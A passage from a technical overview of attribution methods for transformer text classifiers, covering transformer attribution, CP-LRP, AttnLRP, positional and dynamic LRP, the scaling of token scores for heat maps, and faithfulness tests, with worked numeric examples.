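2. Propagate relevance backwards. Use the positive-only rule for layers with learned weights. At skip connections and matrix products, divide the relevance between the two inputs and normalise the result. In each layer $l$ and head $h$, save the relevance $R^{(l,h)}$ of the attention weights.
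3. Backpropagate from the chosen class's output and save the gradients $\nabla A^{(l,h)}$ of the attention weights.
4. Multiply gradients and relevance entry by entry, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix:

$$\bar A^{(l)}=I+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^{(l,h)}\circ R^{(l,h)}\big)^+$$

5. Multiply these matrices from the top layer to the bottom, $C=\bar A^{(L)}\bar A^{(L-1)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}$.
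6. Take the [CLS] row of $C$ and remove the entries of [CLS], [SEP] and any other special tokens.

Chefer and colleagues use the gradients to make the map class-specific. For pictures of both an elephant and a zebra, they found that plain LRP produced nearly the same map for either animal, while their method produced a different map for each. Their method also outperformed rollout and plain LRP in their tests.

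**Normalising the two branches.** The normalisation in step 2 rescales the relevance of $u$ as follows, and treats $v$ in the same way:

$$\bar R^u_j=R^u_j\cdot\frac{\left|\sum_kR^u_k\right|}{\left|\sum_kR^u_k\right|+\left|\sum_kR^v_k\right|}\cdot\frac{\sum_iR_i}{\sum_kR^u_k}$$

Each branch's share of the total depends on the absolute value of its summed relevance. In the example with $a=5$ and $b=6$, the sums are about 552 and −550, so each branch gets roughly half of the 2 units. After normalisation, the entries are about 0.27 and 0.73 in both branches. For a matrix product, both sums equal the incoming total, so the formula halves the relevance of each factor, which undoes the doubling.

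The normalisation has two drawbacks. The entries of $v$ were negative before it and are positive afterwards, so a branch that worked against the output now seems to have supported it. The formula also limits only the total of each branch, not its individual entries. For example, if $u=(e^a,\,1-e^a)$ and $v=(1-e^a,\,e^a)$, again with a relevance of 1 for each entry of the sum, the relevance of each branch already sums to 1 and the normalisation changes nothing. With $a=5$, the individual entries are still about 148 and −147.

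**Combining the heads.** The method multiplies each head's gradient by its relevance and sets negative products to zero before averaging over the heads. Suppose a layer has two heads, and for the attention from [CLS] to "good" their gradients are 2 and −1.2 and their relevances are both 0.1. The products are 0.2 and −0.12, so the combined entry is $(0.2+0)/2=0.1$. Averaging first would give $(0.2-0.12)/2=0.04$. The original formula, $\mathbb{E}_h(\nabla A\circ R)^+$, can be read either way, but a follow-up paper, *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), states that it removes negative contributions before averaging, following the earlier method.

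With this order, negative products in some heads can't cancel positive ones in others. If one head's product is 0.12 and the other eleven heads' products are each −0.12, the token still gets a positive entry of 0.01, whereas averaging first would give it zero.

The product of gradient and relevance is also positive when both are negative, so a gradient of −2 and a relevance of −0.1 give 0.2, the same as a gradient of 2 and a relevance of 0.1. Achtibat and colleagues object that the product approximates a squared relevance, which differs from the usual definition of relevance in LRP. If the relevance of an attention weight were exactly the weight times its gradient, as in the simplest form of LRP, multiplying by the gradient again would give $A(\nabla A)^2$. This is never negative, so evidence against the class would count in its favour. The positive-only rule and the normalisation make the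 actual relevance different, but the objection is still a reason not to treat the final scores as shares of the logit.

**From matrices to token scores.** Take a two-layer classifier with the tokens [CLS], "not" and "good". Suppose the averages in step 4, before adding the identity, are (0, 0.02, 0.1) in the top layer's [CLS] row. In the bottom layer they are (0, 0.03, 0.04) for [CLS], (0, 0, 0) for "not" and (0, 0.2, 0) for "good". The [CLS] row of the product is

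$$(1,\;0.02,\;0.1)\begin{pmatrix}1&0.03&0.04\\0&1&0\\0&0.2&1\end{pmatrix}=(1,\;0.07,\;0.14)$$

The score of "not" is the sum of 0.03 from the bottom layer, 0.02 from the top layer and $0.1\times0.2=0.02$ that reached [CLS] through the position of "good". The 1 for [CLS] comes entirely from the identity matrices. If step 6 kept it, [CLS] would be the brightest token in the map for every review.

### The simplified variant

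The follow-up paper replaces the relevance in step 4 with the attention weights themselves:

$$\bar A^{(l)}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^{(l,h)}\circ A^{(l,h)}\big)^+$$

The method then starts with $C=I$ and goes through the layers from bottom to top, replacing $C$ with $C+\bar A^{(l)}C$ each time. This is the same as multiplying the matrices $I+\bar A^{(l)}$, and the token scores again come from the [CLS] row. The method needs no LRP rules, so developers only have to record the attention weights and their gradients, whereas Transformer attribution requires a custom version of every layer.

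The simplified variant also avoids the double-negative problem, because attention weights are never negative and so each product has the sign of its gradient. Its entries are the same as those that Grad-SAM and the attention games use, but Chefer and colleagues add the multiplication across layers.

That addition may change less than one would expect. Expanding the product gives

$$\prod_l\big(I+\bar A^{(l)}\big)=I+\sum_l\bar A^{(l)}+\text{products of two or more }\bar A^{(l)}$$

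Chefer and colleagues note that the accumulated values are typically small because of the multiplication by gradients. If each row of $\bar A^{(l)}$ sums to 0.01, paths with one attention step contribute 0.12 over twelve layers, while those with two steps contribute 0.0066. The scores are then nearly proportional to those of the [CLS] game that Eggen and colleagues later proposed. They share its weakness of crediting entries from late layers to the token at the same position.

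For models that combine text with images, Chefer and colleagues address the small values by subtracting the identity matrix from the accumulated matrix and rescaling each row of the remainder to sum to 1. They use this rescaling only in the rules for attention between text and images, so the scores for a text encoder such as BERT keep their original scale.

### CP-LRP

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, return to plain LRP, without gradient-weighted attention maps or products across layers. They start with gradient times input, which multiplies each input by its gradient, and rewrite it as an LRP rule. Under this rule, each output $y_j$ of a layer passes the fraction $\frac{x_i}{y_j}\cdot\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$ of its relevance to the input $x_i$.

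They then check where this rule violates conservation, and find two places.

One is the attention head. A token influences the head's output through its value and also by changing the attention weights, and gradient times input counts both effects. Let $q_{ij}$ be the match between tokens $i$ and $j$ before the softmax. If the matches and the inputs average to zero under the attention weights, then

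$$\sum_iR(x_i)+\sum_jR(x'_j)=\sum_jR(y_j)+2\sum_j\text{Cov}_j(q_{:j},x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

where $x$ supplies the keys and values, $x'$ supplies the queries and $f$ is the model's output. The covariance is rarely zero, because the network computes the matches from the same inputs. As a result, some heads count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

The other is LayerNorm, where the violation is much worse. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying its whole input by a constant barely changes the output. The input times its gradient therefore sums to almost nothing:

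$$\sum_iR(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_jR(y_j)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the total relevance remains after propagation through a LayerNorm. In BERT, a LayerNorm follows every skip connection, so relevance cannot bypass it.

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the LayerNorm's divisor as constants while computing the explanation. Both operations then become linear, and the proportional rule conserves relevance. This method is now called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. Implementing it takes a few calls to `detach()`, a function that stops gradients from passing through a value, followed by gradient times input.

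For example, the attention row for "dragged" gives a weight of 0.6 to "plot" and 0.4 to "dragged" itself. If one entry of their value vectors is 1 for "plot" and 3 for "dragged", that entry of the output is $0.6\times1+0.4\times3=1.8$. The proportional rule then splits a relevance of 0.9 into 0.3 for "plot", which contributed 0.6, and 0.6 for "dragged", which contributed 1.2. The attention weights receive no relevance, and neither do the queries and keys used to compute them.

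According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the method's early code applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks but left out the activation step of the feed-forward networks. The usual rule for that step passes relevance through unchanged, since each activation has one input and one output.

### AttnLRP

CP-LRP holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. If "not" affects the output mainly by changing where other tokens attend, CP-LRP assigns it no relevance for that effect. Achtibat and colleagues' AttnLRP therefore divides relevance equally between the attention weights and the values.

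The equal division follows from the Shapley value. In a product of two factors, with zero as the baseline, a factor adds nothing if it joins first and the whole product if it joins second, so each factor's average is one half. For the output $O=AV$, the relevance of an attention weight is

$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2O_{jp}+\varepsilon}R(O_{jp})$$

and the relevance of a value is the same expression summed over $j$ instead of $p$. In the example, the values of "plot" and "dragged" now receive 0.15 and 0.3, and so do their attention weights. This is the same halving that the normalisation in transformer attribution produces for a matrix product. The two methods differ in what they do next, at the softmax.

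Achtibat and colleagues approximate the softmax with a linear function around its actual input. If $z_i$ is a match score and $s_i$ the resulting attention weight, the rule is

$$R(z_i)=z_i\Big(R(s_i)-s_i\sum_kR(s_k)\Big)$$

Match scores of 1.405 for "plot" and 1 for "dragged" produce the weights 0.6 and 0.4. The relevance of these scores is then $1.405\times(0.15-0.6\times0.45)=-0.17$ for "plot" and $1\times(0.3-0.4\times0.45)=0.12$ for "dragged". The score for "plot" has negative relevance because the value of "plot" is below the weighted average, so attending more to it would lower the output. CP-LRP cannot show this effect.

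The two numbers sum to −0.05, although the attention weights had a relevance of 0.45. A bias term absorbs the difference. Achtibat and colleagues justify this because a softmax over $N$ tokens outputs $1/N$ even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from the input. They count the absorbed relevance as preserved, but it never reaches the tokens, so the token scores need not add up to the logit.

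Passing all the relevance through the softmax unchanged is worse. Achtibat and colleagues report that transformer attribution does this, which can give a large relevance to a match score near zero. For example, if a match score of 0.001 is the sum of 2 and −1.999 and receives a relevance of 0.3, dividing that relevance in proportion gives the two terms about 600 and −600. In an example with the language model LLaMA 2, this method produced scores of up to about $10^{15}$ in size, while scores from AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP avoids the problem because the factor $z_i$ in its rule gives almost no relevance to a match score near zero.

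But the same factor makes the relevance scores depend on something that doesn't affect the prediction. Subtracting 1 from both match scores leaves the attention weights at 0.6 and 0.4, but changes the relevance from −0.17 and 0.12 to −0.05 and 0. Similarly, You and colleagues prove that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order in which a network multiplies three factors.

For the remaining operations, AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule in linear layers and passes relevance unchanged through activation functions and the division in LayerNorm. AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP in the deletion tests of Achtibat and colleagues, but You and colleagues found that CP-LRP agreed more closely with leave-one-out scores.

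### Relevance for positions

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that all these methods neglect the position of a token. If an explanation of BERT covers only the word vectors, the share of relevance that belongs to the position vectors disappears, and conservation fails. Their remedy is to treat each input as a pair of a token and a position, and to apply the epsilon rule to the addition:

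$$R(P_i)=P_i\,\frac{R(z_i)}{P_i+E_i+\varepsilon}$$

where $E_i$ is the word vector, $P_i$ is the position vector and $z_i$ is their sum. If one entry is 0.3 in the word vector and 0.1 in the position vector, and their sum has a relevance of 0.8, the word receives 0.6 and the position 0.2.

For BERT, a simpler way to avoid the loss is to stop propagating at the summed vector and give its entire relevance to the token. Ali and colleagues did this when they checked conservation. The positional rule is still useful for finding out whether the classifier responded to a word or to its position in the text.

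Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position, so they have no position vector where relevance propagation could stop. In each layer, Bakish and colleagues assign the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. They build on AttnLRP because CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys.

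The final score of a token is the sum of the positive relevance in its word vector and in its positions across all layers. Discarding the negative relevance breaks the conservation that motivated the method. Suppose an entry is 0.3 in the word vector and −0.2 in the position vector, and their sum of 0.1 has a relevance of 0.1. The word then receives 0.3 and the position −0.2. Dropping the negative value gives the token 0.3, three times the relevance of the sum. Some of the difference between these maps and those of AttnLRP may therefore come from removing negative values rather than from adding positions.

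### DynamicLRP

Rules for attention, LayerNorm and position vectors still have to be built into the code of each model. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) point out that AttnLRP's library needs a custom copy of every architecture it supports. Their framework, DynamicLRP, attaches rules to single tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of whole layers. It has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including every one in RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT.

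The main difficulty is that LRP needs numbers that the software has not stored. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, records the operations of a forward pass so that it can compute gradients. The gradient of $a+b$ is 1 for both inputs, so PyTorch doesn't keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP handles this with what Lee and Millan Arias call a promise:

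1. At the addition, it creates a placeholder for the missing numbers and postpones the division.
2. It continues back through the network until it finds an operation whose result it can recover from stored data.
3. From that result, it recomputes the missing numbers.
4. It divides the postponed relevance and applies the rules of the operations it passed on the way.

Skip connections can block this search because the numbers needed for one branch may lie beyond an operation that has not yet received relevance from the other branch. DynamicLRP then lets the search move ahead of the normal order.

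For additions, Lee and Millan Arias describe a rule based on absolute values:

$$R_a=\frac{|a|}{|a|+|b|}R_c$$

where $c=a+b$. Applied to the entries 148.4 and −147.4 from the skip-connection example, it divides a relevance of 1 into about 0.502 and 0.498. No explosion is possible, since neither share can exceed the relevance that arrived. As with the normalisation in transformer attribution, though, an input that pulled the sum down gets credit for supporting it.

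DynamicLRP is mainly a way to run LRP on any architecture, and its users still have to choose the propagation rules. Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax, as CP-LRP does, in their image-transformer experiment and used the AttnLRP rules for the text model Flan-T5.

### Passes and memory

All these methods need far fewer passes than masking tokens one at a time, except for very short texts.

| Method | Passes for one class | Memory |
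|---|---|---|
| Transformer attribution | One forward, one backward for gradients and one for relevance | Gradients and relevance of all attention weights, besides the usual activations |
| Simplified variant | One forward, one backward | All attention weights and their gradients |
| CP-LRP | One forward, one backward | No more than gradient times input |
| AttnLRP with checkpointing | Two forward, one backward | Grows with the square root of the number of layers |
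| Positional LRP | About the same as AttnLRP | Additional scores for positions |
| DynamicLRP | One forward, one backward, plus recomputed activations | Up to one set of stored tensors per promise |
| Masking one token at a time | One forward per token | Does not grow with the number of layers |

For a text of 512 tokens, BERT-base's 144 attention matrices take up about 150 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, and their gradients take up the same amount. Ali and colleagues report that CP-LRP runs at least as fast as gradient times input because the constants simplify the backward pass.

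Checkpointing saves memory by storing only some activations and recomputing the others in a second forward pass. Achtibat and colleagues list square-root growth in memory use in their table but describe it as logarithmic in their text. Of the two, square-root growth fits a single extra forward pass.

LXT, the AttnLRP library, includes an implementation of the propagation rules that follows the mathematics explicitly but is slow. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes a faster formulation, which multiplies the input by a modified gradient and needs only one backward pass.

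Lee and Millan Arias measured speed and memory use on a twelve-layer image transformer. DynamicLRP explained 9.7 images per second with peak graphics memory of 1.6 gigabytes, while AttnLRP explained 6.0 with 0.96 gigabytes. Plain gradient times input processed 59.9 images per second, but its scores were barely distinguishable from random scores in their faithfulness test.

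## Normalising token scores for display

The raw scores from these methods come in very different units. Rollout scores are shares that sum to 1, while scores from integrated gradients or LRP are parts of a logit and can be negative or larger than 1. A coloured text needs numbers in a fixed range, usually 0 to 1 or −1 to 1. Getting there takes up to five steps:

1. Remove [CLS], [SEP] and any other special tokens.
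2. Merge word pieces into words.
3. Keep negative scores, set them to zero or take absolute values.
4. Rescale the scores.
5. Choose a threshold, if the display highlights only some of the words.

Each step can change which words stand out, and so can the order of the steps.

### Special tokens

Chefer and colleagues keep only the scores for tokens of the actual text, which can discard most of the total. *BERT orig lrp* on Hugging Face, a copy of the project's BERT code, adds the identity matrix in each layer and then divides every row by its sum. The paper's formula omits this division. In the two-layer "not good" example for transformer attribution, the division changes the [CLS] row from (1, 0.07, 0.14) to about (0.83, 0.06, 0.11). Removing [CLS] and rescaling the other two scores to sum to 1 then gives 0.35 and 0.65, about six times their previous values.

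If special tokens hold a share $c$ of the total score, removing them and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 multiplies each remaining score by $1/(1-c)$. A word with a share of 0.05 therefore ends up at 0.5 when special tokens hold 0.9, as does a word with a share of 0.25 when they hold 0.5.

With integrated gradients, the effect of removing [CLS] and [SEP] from the display depends on the baseline. If the baseline keeps these tokens, both score exactly zero, because the method multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so removing them doesn't change the total. With an all-zero baseline, they can receive part of the total, and removing that part means the displayed scores no longer add up to the change in output.

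Sometimes [CLS] has to stay in the display. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) score the hidden states of each layer as well as the input, and they found that [CLS] scored highest in the last layer for sentiment classification. The classification head uses only [CLS] from that layer, so a last-layer map without it would be empty.

### Word pieces

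Suppose a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into three pieces with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, while "dull" is a single token with a score of 0.4. Adding the piece scores gives "unwatchable" 0.6 and ranks it above "dull", but averaging them gives it 0.2 and ranks it below.

Summing the scores of a word's pieces preserves the total, so it suits integrated gradients and LRP, whose scores are meant to add up to the output. It works less well for scores that are never negative, such as those from rollout. If every token in a text scores 0.05, a rare word split into four pieces gets 0.2 just because it was split. Averaging removes this advantage, but under integrated gradients it gives a word in three pieces only a third of its contribution. Yu and colleagues average the pieces even though they use integrated gradients, so their scores understate the contribution of split words.

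The result also depends on whether the program merges word pieces before or after clipping. Adding two pieces with scores of 0.5 and −0.4 gives the word a score of 0.1, but if the program first sets negative scores to zero, the word gets 0.5. Sarpong and Commey add that token scores and word scores are not directly comparable unless the researcher states how the tokens were grouped.

### Four ways to rescale

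For scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the common formulas are

$$\text{sum: }\frac{s_i}{\sum_k s_k}\qquad\text{maximum: }\frac{s_i}{\max_k s_k}$$

$$\text{min-max: }\frac{s_i-\min_k s_k}{\max_k s_k-\min_k s_k}\qquad\text{signed: }\frac{s_i}{\max_k|s_k|}$$

Dividing by the sum only works if the scores have the same sign. Scores of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.9 sum to 0.1, so dividing by the sum gives 8, 2 and −9. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids this.

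Min-max scaling hides the most information about the original scores. The table shows three of the formulas applied to a nearly flat set of scores and a sharply peaked one. Signed scaling would give the same result as dividing by the maximum here, since no score is negative.

| Scheme | Flat: 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 | Peaked: 0.60, 0.30, 0.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| Maximum | 1, 0.97, 0.93 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
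| Min-max | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |

The third token of the flat text looks irrelevant under min-max scaling, although its raw score is 93% of the highest. Every min-max map has at least one fully coloured token and one blank token, however little the scores differ. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero.

Scores that sum to 1 shrink as the text gets longer. Suppose "superb" has a raw score of 2 and every other word has 0.2. The share for "superb" is 0.53 in a review of ten words but 0.09 in a review of a hundred. Rollout scores already sum to 1, so they average 0.083 in a text of 12 tokens and 0.002 in one of 512. It helps to multiply each share by the number of words, which gives the ratio of the word's score to the average. For "superb", the result is 5.3 in the short review and 9.2 in the long one. This ratio measures how much a word stands out, but it doesn't show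 how strongly the word affected the logit.

Special tokens should be removed before rescaling. With the scores 0.83, 0.06 and 0.11 from the earlier example, min-max scaling over all three tokens gives "good" a value of about 0.06, which is displayed as almost white. Removing [CLS] first raises this value to 1.

### Negative scores

Take four words and their scores for the label "positive":

| Word | Raw score | Clipped, then maximum | Absolute, then maximum | Signed | Min-max |
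|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| acting | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| dragged | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Clipping negative scores to zero makes "dragged" look as irrelevant as "the", while taking absolute values makes it look like stronger support for "positive" than "acting". *Tutorial NLP Demonstration*, a notebook for the evaluation library Quantus, takes absolute values and then divides by the maximum. This is reasonable for showing which words had any effect, provided the caption mentions it.

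Of the four methods, only signed scaling shows opposing evidence correctly. LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* divides the scores by the largest absolute score before drawing a map. Seldon's *integrated gradients transformers*, an example for film reviews, gets the same result by setting the ends of the colour scale to plus and minus the largest absolute score. *Explainable AI* (2026) also keeps signs, in a variant of integrated gradients that combines scores from several layers of BERT.

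When token scores have mixed signs, min-max scaling maps zero to a value that varies from text to text. In this example, the score for "the" changes from 0 to 0.33. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, the documentation of another LRP library, describes a default colour map that runs from blue at 0 through white at 0.5 to red at 1. On this map, "acting" would be white and "the" would be pale blue, as if it counted against the label. The documentation recommends min-max scaling for maps that run from white to a single colour, but "the" would still be faintly red on a white-to-red map.

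### Thresholds

When Chefer and colleagues compared BERT's token scores with passages that people had marked, they selected the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, with $k$ from 10 to 80. They avoided a score cutoff because it could favour some methods. But a fixed $k$ does not adjust for the length of the text. The sentence "The acting was superb, but the plot dragged." has ten tokens without [CLS] and [SEP], so even the smallest $k$ would highlight all of it.

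Yu and colleagues instead keep the top tokens that together make up half of the attribution mass. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest as $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$, this is the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{(j)}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_{(j)}$$

The number of highlighted tokens now depends on how concentrated the scores are. The rule selects two of the three tokens in the flat example above and one in the peaked example. After min-max scaling, it selects one in both, so it should be applied before that step. Dividing by the sum or the maximum doesn't change the selection.

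Applying the rule to signed scores requires a definition of mass. Scores of 4, −4, 1 and 1 sum to 2, so the first token alone would hold twice the total. If mass is the sum of absolute values, the total is 10 and the rule selects the first two tokens, although their scores have opposite signs.

For images, Chefer and colleagues also used the mean of each map as a threshold. Min-max scaling doesn't change which scores exceed it, because it shifts and stretches the mean along with the scores.

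### Comparisons across texts, classes and concepts

| Scores | Tokens of one text | Texts | Classes | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, from integrated gradients or LRP | Size and sign | Yes, with the same method, output and baseline | Yes, for logits of one classifier | Only if the concept scores have a common scale |
| Divided by the sum | Ratios | Shares, at similar lengths | Shares, not strength | Shares, not strength |
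| Divided by the maximum or largest absolute value | Ratios, and signs if kept | Ranks and ratios, not strength | Ranks and ratios, not strength | Ranks and ratios, not strength |
| Min-max | Ranks and relative gaps | Ranks only | Ranks only | Ranks only |

Suppose the strongest word for "positive" adds 2.0 to the "positive" logit, and the strongest word for "negative" adds 0.1 to the "negative" logit. If a program divides each map by its own maximum, both words appear in full colour and the evidence looks balanced. Dividing both maps by 2.0 instead gives the two words scores of 1 and 0.05. A set of reviews can also share one divisor, although some maps will look nearly blank.

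Some methods set the scale of the scores before propagating relevance to the tokens. Transformer attribution, for example, starts from a relevance of 1 whether the logit is 5 or 0.5. The LXT guide starts from the logit itself, so the token scores reflect the logit's size.

Concepts are harder to compare than classes because a concept score often has no natural unit. If the score is the dot product of a hidden state and a direction, doubling the direction's length doubles every token score without changing the concept. Giving all directions the same length removes this dependence on length. Scaling each concept's map separately does not make concepts comparable, because a barely present concept then looks as vivid as one that dominates the text.

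### Display code in practice

According to the project's README, as listed by Ecosyste.ms, the released code for transformer attribution includes a BERT notebook for sentiment analysis. The code for images, which Analytics India Magazine reprints, uses min-max scaling. Hugging Face's *Attention Rollout*, a demo built on the same project, explains the predictions of a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. For rollout, the demo's code on Hugging Face does the following:

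1. Multiply the attention matrices from the eighth layer upwards, unless the user chooses another starting layer.
2. Apply min-max scaling.
3. Multiply all scores by −1 if the predicted label is "negative".
4. Drop the first and last tokens, and any padding, from the list of words.
5. Pass the words and scores to Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, to colour them.

After the third step, a score's sign shows only which label the classifier predicted, because rollout scores are never negative. In a review that the classifier labels "negative", the word "superb" appears deep red if its score is high, even if the word counted against that label.

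The fourth step can put colours on the wrong words. Captum pairs words with scores in order and raises no error if there are more scores than words. If a program removes [CLS] from the words but not from the scores, every word gets the colour of the token before it. The demo's display code trims only the words, so its colours are correct only if the scores it receives already exclude the one for [CLS].

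Captum's text display clips scores to the range from −1 to 1 without rescaling them, so raw scores of 1.2 and 4 get the same green. Positive scores below 0.02 stay white, which would leave most of a 512-token rollout map blank. A score of 1 is shown at 50% lightness and a score of −1 at 60%, so positive scores look stronger than negative scores of the same size.

Captum's image display rescales scores. By default, it sets the scale after cutting off the highest scores that together make up 2% of the total. On a text of up to 50 tokens, this cut would have no effect, because the highest score is always at least 2% of the total.

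The text display has a column for a total attribution score, but the demo fills it with the constant 1. Entering the sum of the raw scores there would preserve some of the information that rescaling removes.

### Reporting the scaling

Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist in 2026. Under its second item, which covers display, researchers should state what counts as a feature and whether the scores are signed, absolute, normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured.

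Naming the scheme isn't enough to reverse it. To recover a raw score from a min-max value $d_i$, a reader needs the minimum and the maximum:

$$s_i=\min_k s_k+d_i\,\big(\max_k s_k-\min_k s_k\big)$$

For the other schemes, the divisor is enough to recover the raw scores. A report that clips values, drops signs or merges pieces should also publish the raw token scores, because no constant can restore them. The checklist doesn't include the constants, and Sarpong and Commey's two sample reports describe the features without mentioning any display transform.

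A caption for the "not good" example could read: "Colours show Transformer attribution for the 'positive' logit across all layers, with rows divided by their sums. Special tokens (83% of the total) were removed, and no word pieces were merged. Negative products were set to zero before averaging heads. Scores were min-max scaled (minimum 0.058, maximum 0.108), and no threshold was applied." A reader can work out from this that "good", shown in full colour, scored less than twice as much as "not", which appears blank.

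## Testing token scores against the classifier's behaviour

A heat map can have sensible scaling and a complete caption and still highlight words that the classifier hardly uses. Researchers check for this by removing words from the text and running the classifier again, which tests faithfulness. They also compare the highlighted words with words that people marked as reasons for the label. This measures plausibility, because the comparison doesn't depend on how the classifier responds.

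### The tests on a four-word review

In an invented example, a classifier scores a review made up of the words "superb", "moving", "film" and "slow". The output $f$ is the "positive" logit minus the "negative" logit. "Superb" alone adds 2.0 and "moving" alone adds 1.8, but together they add only 2.4 because they partly repeat each other. "Film" adds 0.2 and "slow" subtracts 1.0. The full review therefore has $f = 1.6$, which corresponds to a probability of 0.83 for "positive".

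Suppose one method gives the four words signed scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0 and −0.6, and an attention-based method gives them 0.25, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.4.

**Leave-one-out correlation.** The leave-one-out score of a token is the drop in output when that token alone is missing:

$$\text{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

The four leave-one-out scores are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0. The test measures the Pearson correlation between these scores and the map, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and around 0 for unrelated scores. The signed map gets 0.92 and the attention map gets −0.86. Much of this difference comes from the sign. With the absolute values of the leave-one-out scores, the attention map's correlation becomes 0.90, because "slow" has the largest effect. A low correlation for an attention-based method can therefore mean that it gave the right words high scores but could not show the direction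 of their effects.

**Deletion curves.** The tester removes tokens one at a time and records the output after each removal. The output should fall quickly if the most relevant tokens are removed first, and stay high if the least relevant are removed first. With the signed map, the outputs after one, two and three deletions are 1.0, −0.8 and −1.0 in the first order and 2.6, 2.4 and 2.0 in the second. The gap between the two orders' average outputs summarises both curves. A random order has an expected gap of zero, because its reverse is also a random order.

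**Comprehensiveness and sufficiency.** These tests come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. They take a set $R$ of top-scoring tokens and the probability $p$ of the predicted label:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x_{\setminus R})\qquad\text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(x_R)$$

where $x_{\setminus R}$ is the text without those tokens and $x_R$ contains nothing else. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), researchers often report both in order to separate necessary evidence from evidence that is nearly sufficient.

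**Token F1.** If people marked the set $M$ and the map highlights $R$, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|R\cap M|}{|R|+|M|}$$

Suppose they marked "superb" and "moving". The table shows all the results, with two highlighted words per map.

| Test | Signed map | Attention map | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out correlation | 0.92 | −0.86 | Higher |
| Mean output, most relevant first | −0.27 | 2.13 | Lower |
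| Mean output, least relevant first | 2.33 | 0.40 | Higher |
| Gap between the two | 2.60 | −1.73 | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.52 | −0.05 | Higher |
| Sufficiency | −0.08 | 0.10 | Lower |
| Token F1 (plausibility) | 1.00 | 0.50 | Higher |

The signed map's sufficiency is negative because keeping only "superb" and "moving" removes "slow", which makes the classifier more confident than it was on the full review.

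Each test has variants that make results hard to compare across papers. DeYoung and colleagues average comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts only whether the predicted label changes, so it misses drops in confidence that don't change the label. AOPC ("area over the perturbation curve") means the average drop in output in some papers and the average remaining output in others, so whether a high value is good can depend on which definition a paper uses.

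### The 2021 results for transformer attribution

The first evidence for transformer attribution came mostly from images. Chefer and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and measured how often the classifier was still right. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve was 17.0% for transformer attribution, 20.1% for rollout, 24.0% for last-layer attention and 41.9% for plain LRP. When they masked the least relevant pixels first, the area was 54.2% for transformer attribution and 53.1% for rollout.

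These are fairly small improvements over rollout. They grew slightly, with results of 16.0% and 55.0%, when the map explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, which rollout can't do. When Chefer and colleagues used only the layer closest to the output, without multiplying across layers, the results were 18.0% and 52.4%. Most of the advantage over last-layer attention therefore came from combining gradients with relevance, and tracing the scores through the lower layers added between one and two points.

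For text, the 2021 paper only compared the methods' token scores with marked passages in film reviews. Transformer attribution had a higher token F1 than the other methods at every cutoff from 10 to 80 tokens. This comparison measures plausibility, and the paper didn't test whether deleting the highlighted words changed BERT's prediction.

### Leave-one-out scores on BERT

You et al. ran that kind of test on BERT-base classifiers for film reviews, using single sentences from SST and full reviews from IMDB. To remove a token, they changed the attention mask so that no other token could attend to it, then recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. For each text, they correlated these changes with each method's map, and they averaged the correlations across texts. The deletion columns below show the mean logit that remained after tokens were removed.

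| Method | Correlation | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST** | | | | |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
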